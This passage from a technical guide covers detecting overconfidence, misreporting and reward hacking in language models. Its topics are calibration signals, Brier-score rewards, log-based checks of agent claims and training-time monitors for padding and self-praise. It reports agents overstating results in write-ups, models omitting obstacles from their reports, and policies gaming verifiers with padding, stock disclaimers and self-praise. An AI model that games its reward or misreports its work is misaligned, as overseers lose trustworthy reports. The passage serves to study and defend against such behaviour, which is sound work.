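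Word lists also ignore context. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) used both a word list and a language model to test, across 85 interviews, whether four public commentators sounded more certain when discussing bad news. For the investor Ray Dalio, monthly counts of negative and emphatic words had a correlation of 0.851. When a language model classified each sentence instead, the correlation was 0.206. The word list counted "never absolutely totally confident" as a sign of high certainty. It also treated "risk" as a hedge, although in an interview about finance the word often just names the topic.

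Chen studied human speech, and the language model's labels are imperfect, although a second model gave similar results. A word list would be just as likely to make these errors in model answers. It could count "certain" in "I'm not certain" as confidence, or "may" in "Patients may take this with food" as doubt when it gives permission. It would also find nothing to count in a plain statement such as "The capital is Sydney".

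A model rater reads the whole sentence and estimates how sure it would sound to a reader. The estimate should be a range, because readers differ. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages read 80 answers per language and gave the lowest and highest confidence each one conveyed. The average range was 0.23 wide in English and 0.29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful answers higher ratings than speakers of the other languages, while Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower ratings. A rater tuned on English could therefore misjudge answers in other languages.

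Terranova and colleagues then tested three ways of predicting these ratings. The most accurate looked up the most similar phrases that people had already rated and averaged their ratings. Its mean error was 0.075, compared with 0.152 for a small fine-tuned model and 0.183 for a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. One language model had written all 560 answers, so new phrases probably resembled the stored ones closely, and lookup may do less well on more varied text. Whichever method developers use, they should check it against human ratings of the kind of answers it will rate. They would avoid many disputes over borderline wording by flagging an answer only when its chance of being right falls below the whole range of confidence that readers perceive in it.

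### Why the same marker means different things

One can measure how often a model is right when it writes "probably" and treat that figure as the word's meaning, but the figure is less accurate when applied to a different set of questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with seven models and seven sets of questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when a marker's accuracy on some questions was applied to others from the same set, and 17.7 points when it was applied to a different set.

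The likely reason is that models use the same markers on easy and hard questions. In that study, the accuracy of answers containing a given marker followed the model's overall accuracy on each question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model writes "probably" regardless of difficulty, its "probably" answers will be right more often on an easy test than on a hard one.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models on 11 datasets and compared each uncertainty marker with the model's internal confidence in the sentence, estimated by how rarely its other sampled answers contradicted it. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within one dataset and 0.26 across datasets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were 0.08 and 0.12. Most models appeared to rank their markers in a fairly consistent order, but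 much of this consistency came from sentences without hedges. When those sentences were excluded, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

A table stating that "probably" means 70% is therefore valid only for the model and the kind of task that produced it.

### Hedges as a warning of errors

A detector could skip estimating correctness if models reliably hedged when they were likely to be wrong. Sadi and colleagues tested whether they do in *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), using 142 factual questions and five open-weight models. They asked each question both in full and without the detail that identified its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

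They coded each answer as hedged ("I think"), assertive ("definitely") or qualified, a middle level that included plain statements and words such as "likely". Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers were not hedged, and the share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, so searching for strong words would have found almost none of the errors.

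Models did hedge more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers compared with 11.1% of right ones. But the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. (AUROC is another name for the AUC used earlier.) A short calculation shows why it is so low. For a signal with only two values, hedged or not,

AUROC = (share of wrong answers hedged + share of right answers not hedged) ÷ 2 = (0.247 + 0.889) ÷ 2 = 0.57,

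which is close to the reported figure for all three levels. A hedge misses three-quarters of the errors, and its absence is weak reassurance, since 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

Removing the identifying detail from a question made little difference to how often the models hedged. They asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered nearly all the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% when the question was complete, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or the subject the model had assumed.

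The 75.3% figure could overstate how many errors came without any warning, because the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging and the middle level contained some weak hedges. The study's two raters agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, but both had often marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers had to recode 247 labels. A developer testing a detector should therefore decide in advance how to label responses that ask a question or decline to answer.

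### Estimating the chance of being right

When a reference answer or a reliable source is available, checking the answer's claims against it is best. Otherwise, a developer can use signals from the model that wrote the answer.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Measure how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens | Low for fluent inventions, and many providers don't supply the probabilities |
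| Agreement across samples | Ask the question about ten times and take the share of samples that give the commonest answer | Costs ten times as much, and a repeated mistake looks certain |
| Self-verification | Ask the same model whether its answer is correct | Depends on the model, task and prompt |

The entropy of one token is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is that token's probability. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. Averaging over an answer gives a single figure, but that average includes uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts.

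How well a confidence signal is calibrated depends on the format of the question. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues compared several signals from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities for the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, then the answer's wording, then percentages the models stated. When the models answered without options, average token probability had a calibration error of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for wording. Both results are poor, since calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands of similar confidence.

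The performance of self-verification varies even more. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared it with average token probabilities on five small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it raised the model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and it did worse than token probabilities for two other models. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. These results fit the idea that self-verification catches reasoning errors more easily than misconceptions the model has learned, although Phalod cautions that comparing the two benchmarks is not a clean test of that explanation.

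Models are also more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answer either as the model's previous reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, the model gave "true" a probability 0.158 higher on average. When models chose their confidence from a verbal scale, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 0.268. Presenting the answer as the user's during self-verification is an easy way to reduce this bias.

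None of these signals is automatically a probability. A signal might rank answers well but still put the chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60%. One remedy, called Platt scaling, fits the formula

chance of being right = σ(w × signal + b)

to answers already known to be right or wrong, where σ is the logistic function and w and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The fit needs repeating after each round of training. In the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruction tuning raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 67.7% to 69.8% but raised the calibration error of its token probabilities from 0.04 to 0.24. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made token probabilities better at ranking right answers above wrong ones even as it worsened their calibration, so the signal may still be useful once rescaled.

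### The limits of text alone

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that a verifier that sees only an answer's text can't reliably tell knowledge from plausible invention. They imagine a question about the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. The model should report the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. But a model that receives only the question must respond with the same probabilities in both cases. To be honest in both with an error probability of at most ε, it would have to give the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and also decline with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities sum to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no model can meet both requirements.

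Giving the model access to documents removes that obstacle, but training can still fail if the verifier lacks the resources to check an invented conclusion. The verifier then gives the same text the same reward whether or not the study exists, so the reward can't train the model to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't. A second judge doesn't help if it receives only what the verifier passes on.

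The proofs follow from their assumptions, but real systems may not meet those assumptions. A model trained on text that discusses a real study differs from one trained in a world without the study, so its answers can depend on the facts even when its prompt doesn't. The training argument also covers only answers that the verifier lacks the resources to check, and a model might learn caution from questions with known answers and apply it to others. An answer's text also carries some information, since length alone had an AUC of 0.63 in the paper's experiment. The argument is best read as a warning that even a careful judge will be unable to tell some invented answers from knowledgeable ones by reading them.

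Mason and Anand gave four models 200 questions, half with known answers and half about things such as imaginary people, fictional diseases and future events. Token entropy separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.757, while no single text feature exceeded 0.70. The models' self-reported confidence did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models tended to report more confidence when inventing an answer.

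They also measured how much a limited number of checks would improve accuracy. The system chose some answers to check and declined to answer whenever a check found a fabrication. Without any checks, accuracy was 75.8%.

| How the system chose answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Entropy, with source lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

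Entropy helps select the answers that are more likely to be invented, and checking those answers corrects the errors. If checks fix every error they find, checking a random 30% of answers would raise accuracy to about 83%, so choosing them by entropy adds roughly another seven points.

Checking citations requires outside evidence because models write invented references fluently, with low entropy, while the details of real references can produce higher entropy. Selecting high-entropy citations for checking would therefore pick the wrong ones. Looking up whether the source exists avoids this problem and raised accuracy slightly at the 20% and 30% levels. A full check would also confirm that the source supports the claim, because a real paper can be cited for a false statement.

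Mason and Anand suggest that entropy is hard to fake because ordinary training can't change it without also affecting correctness. The Qwen3 4B result weakens this argument, since instruction tuning greatly changed the model's token probabilities but barely changed its accuracy. Mason and Anand leave open whether a model trained specifically to produce low entropy could defeat the method.

### Checking claims of completed work

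For an agent, useful outside evidence often already exists in the log of its commands, tool calls and results. A claim such as "I ran all the tests and they passed" breaks down into facts that a program can check:

- whether the test command ran at all;
- whether it ran after the last change to the code;
- how many of the tests it covered;
- whether any failed or stopped early.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, but their write-ups made the results sound better than they were. A verifier that read only the write-ups could have rewarded the exaggeration. Developers could check each reported figure against the experiment's output, then check whether the figures support the conclusion, since a write-up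 can overstate what correct numbers show.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two of its tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra not to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

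A verifier that only checks each sentence of the report against the log will miss problems the report omits. If an agent writes "I analysed the monthly sales files" after one of the twelve files failed to open, the sentence still has a matching entry in the log. The verifier should therefore also start from the log, list the failed commands, missing files, skipped steps and changes of plan, decide which could affect the result, and confirm that the report mentions them. The report can leave out a retry that succeeded a second later, but it should mention a missing month of data.

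Logs can also mislead verifiers. In Jeffries' archive experiments, verifiers accepted false claims because some search tools reported more complete searches than they had carried out. Tools should therefore record how much they searched and where they stopped. Mason and Anand recommend storing a link from each claim to its source as structured data rather than as text the model writes. They note that a system can still supply a false link, but a verifier can detect this by following the link.

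### Rescoring after neutralising the wording

A gap between an answer's tone and its evidence shows that the answer is overconfident, but not that the verifier rewarded the overconfidence. A test similar to the deletion test for padding can measure that reward.

1. Remove strengtheners, hedges and claims of having checked. Keep the facts, conditions and evidence.
2. Have the same model rewrite the original with its confidence unchanged, to serve as a control.
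3. Score both rewritten versions with the same verifier and settings.
4. Calculate credit for certainty = score of the control − score of the neutral version.

Suppose the original answer scores 8.2, a control rewrite that keeps the confident wording scores 8.0, and a neutral rewrite scores 7.3. The confident wording added 0.7 points, and the other 0.2 came from rewriting. If the answer had only a 40% chance of being right, those 0.7 points were unwarranted. The neutral rewrite should use plain statements without hedges, because many verifiers penalise hedges, which would make the effect of confident wording look larger than it is.

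This test misses the most common kind of overconfidence in Sadi and colleagues' results, a wrong answer stated plainly, because there is nothing to remove. The tester can instead add the hedge that the evidence calls for and score the answer again. If "The capital is Sydney" scores 5.0 and "I think the capital is Sydney, but I'm not sure" scores 3.5, leaving out the hedge raises the score by 1.5 points, which violates the ideal ordering described earlier.

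*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that could produce such versions. Several language models rate how confident an answer sounds, and Platt scaling converts the rating into a target based on past accuracy. The system then finds hedges whose ratings are close to the target and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On questions similar to those used for fitting, this improved calibration by up to 58%.

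Yeh and colleagues used the system to correct answers, not to test verifiers. Their method can also take its target from token probabilities or agreement across samples. Either would suit this test better, because Sadi and colleagues found that wording alone hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### The Brier score

Once an answer's confidence is expressed as a number, the Brier score measures how well it fits the outcome:

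Brier score = (stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 95% confidence, the average cost is

0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.0015 + 0.3610 = 0.3625.

If it states 60%, the average cost is

0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

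For any chance p and stated confidence q, the expected cost is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) part comes from the uncertainty of the answer itself, and no choice of q can reduce it. The (q − p)² part is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Here the penalty for claiming 95% is 0.35² = 0.1225. Claiming 25% carries the same penalty, because the score penalises understatement as heavily as overstatement of the same size.

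That symmetry matters because a policy can easily defeat a detector that merely penalises strong words or rewards hedges by adding "I think" to every answer. Some of the hesitation in model text already looks decorative. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people and found "performed hesitancy", a tone of doubt without a stated basis, about twice as often in the models' essays. The prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so the models might hedge less without that instruction.

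Blanket hedging can even pass a check of average calibration. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half have a 25% chance, so 60% are right overall.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 95% or 25%, as appropriate | 0 | 0.1175 |
| 95% for every answer | 0.35 | 0.3625 |

The calibration error is zero in the first two rows, but a reader who sees 60% on every answer can't tell good answers from bad ones. The Brier score is much better when the model states high confidence where justified. A useful test set therefore includes sound answers stated firmly, which should pass, and easy questions answered with needless doubt, which should lower the model's score.

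### Training with the Brier score

The Brier score can also serve as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence level with each answer and trained it on

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. This might seem to encourage deliberately wrong answers, since a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving one with 0% confidence. But when a model states its confidence accurately, the expected reward works out as p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while the deliberate mistake earns 0.

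Not every proper scoring rule is safe in this way. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 even with perfectly stated confidence, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with accuracy of 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so some of the caution carried over to unfamiliar tasks, although the remaining error was large.

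Two other papers support the choice of score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward. It starts with a model that should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, then averages the reward over all possible thresholds. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes with a version of the Brier score and proves that this score favours the confidence value closest to the true chance of being right.

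Later results on accuracy were less favourable. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained several models on mathematics problems and compared the Brier method with its own, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalises a mismatch between the two confidence levels when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

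| Model and test | Correctness only | With Brier term | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 47.2%, 0.48 | 51.0%, 0.22 | 51.6%, 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, other tasks | 40.5%, 0.53 | 42.1%, 0.28 | 43.3%, 0.19 |

The Brier term lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by 7.4 points, and RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss. Both methods improved calibration in every row, but a gap of 17 to 28 points remained on the other tasks.

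Part of RL-ARC's advantage may come from making models more cautious in general. If its two extra penalties have the same weight λ, the reward is highest when the model states a confidence of

p ÷ [1 + λp(1 − p)],

which is below the true chance p unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With λ = 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to state 48%. That downward push helps when a model is overconfident, as these models were, but it could make a well-calibrated model understate its confidence.

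All of these methods train the number that a model states, which may not match its prose. A model could learn to report 60% confidence and still write "The capital is definitely Sydney", so the wording needs a separate rating.

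## Spotting padding and self-praise during training

A verifier that passed every test before training can still reward behavior the policy learns hundreds of steps later. Developers therefore need to repeat some measurements during training, including some that don't depend on the training verifier.

### Why a rising score isn't enough

The training score can rise because answers improve or because the policy exploits a bias in the scoring. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions three times, with small differences in how they applied the rubrics. Late in training, the three versions earned 94.8%, 96.3% and 95.7% of the available reward on their training questions. On new questions, a stronger judge not used in training gave them 50.4%, 56.8% and 57.4%. The first version had scored as high as 67.5% with that judge earlier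 in its run, but its training score didn't show the decline.

Such an outside judge is called a reference judge. Its scores belong in the log next to several simpler measurements.

| What to log | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length, and the share of answers cut off at the limit | Fast growth or sudden collapse | Useful answers may also grow |
| Number of claims, and how many are wrong | Surplus content and added errors | A person or model has to list and check the claims |
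| Share of answers with strengtheners, hedges or claims of having checked | Changes in expressed confidence | Means little without accuracy |
| Reference judge's score | Training reward that no longer reflects quality | The judge may share the verifier's or the rubric's faults |

Length is the easiest of these to record and to misread. In the medical experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under a weak verifier and 2.8 times under a strong one. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved on an outside medical benchmark for most of its run, so growth alone would have been a poor reason to stop it. Steady length doesn't rule out padding either, since Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment produced explanations that were short but padded.

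Changes are easier to interpret when the log follows the same questions throughout. In the medical experiments, answers that met more criteria didn't seem to contain more wrong claims when all the questions were pooled, because hard questions led to both low rubric scores and many errors. After each question's own average was subtracted, answers that met more criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more wrong claims (0.18), while the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.03). The policy seems to have added errors mainly by saying more, so a log that recorded only the error rate would not have shown them.

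### The exploitation rate

The same study measures how much of a policy's recent gain in score a reference judge would reject. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, the policy answers a fixed set of 300 questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that every reference judge rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

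If a policy gains credit for criteria worth 20 points, and the reference judges all reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. The rate counts only new credits, so it excludes mistakes the verifier was already making about the starting model.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the reference judges.

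| Training run | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, strong verifier | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their medical rate under the weak verifier again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

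The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. Some went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, some to points the answer only implied, and some to text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The last group shows an obvious way for padding to earn credit, because a paragraph of general background can touch on many topics. Both verifiers made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

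Requiring all three reference judges to reject a criterion keeps the estimate low, but some of the 15% to 21% may still reflect the judges' own errors. Measured against medical experts' labels, their joint verdict had an average F1 of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for the strong training verifier alone and 76.3 for the weak one. The rate can also rise without new exploitation, because some verdicts change by chance between checkpoints, and these changes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows.

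Results on an outside benchmark make that harmless explanation less likely for the weak verifier. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved until step 350 and then stayed roughly level.

### A signal that needs no judge

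Running three expensive judges on every criterion at every checkpoint may cost too much. The study's alternative, the self-internalization gap, uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy answers each question ten times with the rubric included in its instructions. The developer then calculates how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)],

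taken per token. If the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write, unaided, roughly what it would write if it could see the criteria.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training score kept rising until the end or very near it. Growing answer length doesn't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

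A developer who trains the policy already has the probabilities, so the signal takes little extra computation. But it measures progress towards the rubric and can't reveal faults in it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing while the answers got worse in other ways.

### When the rubric itself rewards padding

At the end of that run, the three reference judges compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, were as follows.

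| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Criteria asking for a safety disclaimer improved more than any other type, from 25.6% met to 60.4%. A policy can satisfy them with a stock sentence, such as advice to see a doctor. Criteria that forbid something, such as inventing facts, fell from 59.4% met to 53.0%.

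The judges' instructions may have strengthened the result. Judges were to give the lowest rating for factual correctness to any answer with five or more false claims, whatever its length, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it gives a longer answer with the same error rate a lower rating. No people compared the answers in the study. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew by a factor of only 1.7, the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges preferred the starting model on about 57% of the questions where neither panel tied.

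A stronger verifier still helped. In the medical runs, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. To detect the remaining loss, a developer has to compare answers without the rubric at least occasionally.

### The overclaim fraction

Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure than the exploitation rate. It needs one reference judge and one checkpoint:

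overclaim fraction = criteria the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects ÷ all criteria.

The underclaim fraction counts the opposite disagreements, and together the two account for the difference between the judges:

training judge's pass rate − reference judge's pass rate = overclaim fraction − underclaim fraction.

After 600 steps of medical training, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 48.7%. The 39.0-point difference is the overclaim rate (41.5%) minus the underclaim rate (2.5%). Almost all the errors favoured the policy, which a single average score wouldn't show.

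The researchers scored the medical answers every 20 steps. The reference judge's score rose with the training judge's until about step 240, peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. A growing bias in the reference judge against the policy's new style could explain the fall, so the researchers also examined the answers. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit.

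Rubric Dropout, the paper's remedy, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Every answer in a GRPO group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A stock heading that satisfies one criterion earns nothing in steps where that criterion is left out. Dropping about half of the criteria cut the average overclaim fraction late in training from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical questions and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science questions. The reference judge's scores were 2.0 points higher on medical questions and 7.0 points higher on science questions than without dropout. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small medical gain could be chance. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, so training still needs monitoring.

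### Late discovery of self-praise

To find out how quickly a policy discovers a bias, it helps to know exactly what the bias is. Wang and colleagues plant one on purpose in their training environment, which they call CHERRL. One judge scores an answer normally, and a second looks for a chosen feature. The policy receives

reward = normal score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if not. The normal score serves as the measure of quality, and two of the researchers who rescored a sample by hand differed from it by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

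The planted features were particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, a fixed format, and self-praise, such as a closing claim that the answer meets the user's needs well. Length was not among them. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on health questions and on instruction-following tasks. They defined the start of reward hacking as the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result to limit the effect of an arbitrary cut-off.

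| Task and planted bias | Onset | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association. The odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so rewarding good answers probably suppressed it at first. The policies learned to use it only after more than 450 steps. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but a log with no self-praise at step 400 is weak evidence that the verifier doesn't reward it.

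In five of the six runs, once the policy had found the bias, the feature's incidence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, so checkpoints 100 steps apart could miss most of the change. Self-praise did the most damage. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

In two further runs, the policy never exploited the bias, which concerned tone on instruction tasks in one run and fixed formats on health questions in the other. Both the tone and the formats were rare in the policy's answers, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy tends to exploit habits it already has.

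### An agent that reads the log

The last column of the table comes from a language-model agent that Wang and colleagues built to find the onset from ordinary training records. The agent is given the step number, question, answer, rubric and overall reward, but not the separate bonus. It samples answers from across the run and generates a hypothesis about what has changed. It then counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps and searches more closely where the count rises.

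Its best version missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps, and most of that error came from the fixed-format run, where the habit emerged gradually. A general coding agent using the same language model missed by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving that monitor the reward as well didn't reduce the misses. The agent cost about five cents per run.

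The agent read completed logs, so it could compare early answers with the fully developed habit, whereas a live monitor at step 482 would have seen only the first signs of it. All six test runs also contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

The lack of a planted length bias also limits the test, because CHERRL has reference onset steps only for planted biases. In the health run with planted self-praise, one of the coding agents blamed growing length and put the onset at step 158, about 300 steps before the reference. This counts as a large error in the comparison, but the answers may have been getting longer by then.

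A person can follow the agent's method by finding a recurring feature in late high-scoring answers, counting it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely around the point where the count rises. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints doesn't work. An early version of the agent did that and placed the start of one habit at step 631, the end of the run, when it had actually begun at step 116.

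### Training an auditor to recognise exploits

When a learned reward model supplies the score, its internal state may reveal more than the score does. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two models against each other. One, the Hacker, learns to earn high reward while escaping detection. The other, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is genuine. In a second stage, the trained Auditor adjusts the reward for an ordinary policy:

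adjusted reward = original reward × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ.

With γ = 2, the value that worked best for length, an answer with a 90% chance of being genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one with a 20% chance keeps 4%. The formula works only with rewards of zero or more, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

The length experiment measured ROUGE-L (overlap in wording with a reference summary) and how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summary to the starting model's. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

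| Method | How it works | Average tokens | ROUGE-L | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | 142 | 22.8 | |
| PPO | Standard reinforcement learning on the original reward | 341 | 24.1 | 56.2% |
| PPO with KL penalty | Also discourages moving far from the starting model | 261 | 23.5 | 57.6% |
| Ensemble | Averages several reward models | 219 | 23.6 | 58.8% |
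| InFoRM | Limits the information the reward model can use | 206 | 23.9 | 60.8% |
| Adv-RM | Retrains the reward model on answers that separate reward models disagree about | 198 | 24.1 | 62.7% |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 192 | 24.3 | 62.4% |
| RM-FT | Retrains the reward model on the Hacker's answers | 184 | 23.8 | 61.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Adjusts each reward with the Auditor | 157 | 25.0 | 67.2% |

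The audited policy wrote less than half as much as the one from standard training and scored higher on both quality measures, so much of the removed text was probably padding. The comparison with RM-FT is the most informative because both methods used the Hacker's answers. Training an Auditor on them worked better than using them to repair the reward model. However, ROUGE-L in its usual form also penalizes surplus words, so it doesn't measure quality independently of length.

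The Auditor had a false-positive rate of 4.4% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on length. Assuming false positives are genuine answers flagged as exploits, about 30% of its flags would be false alarms if a tenth of all answers were exploits. Genuine high-scoring answers kept 78.8% of their reward on average, while exploits kept 5.4%.

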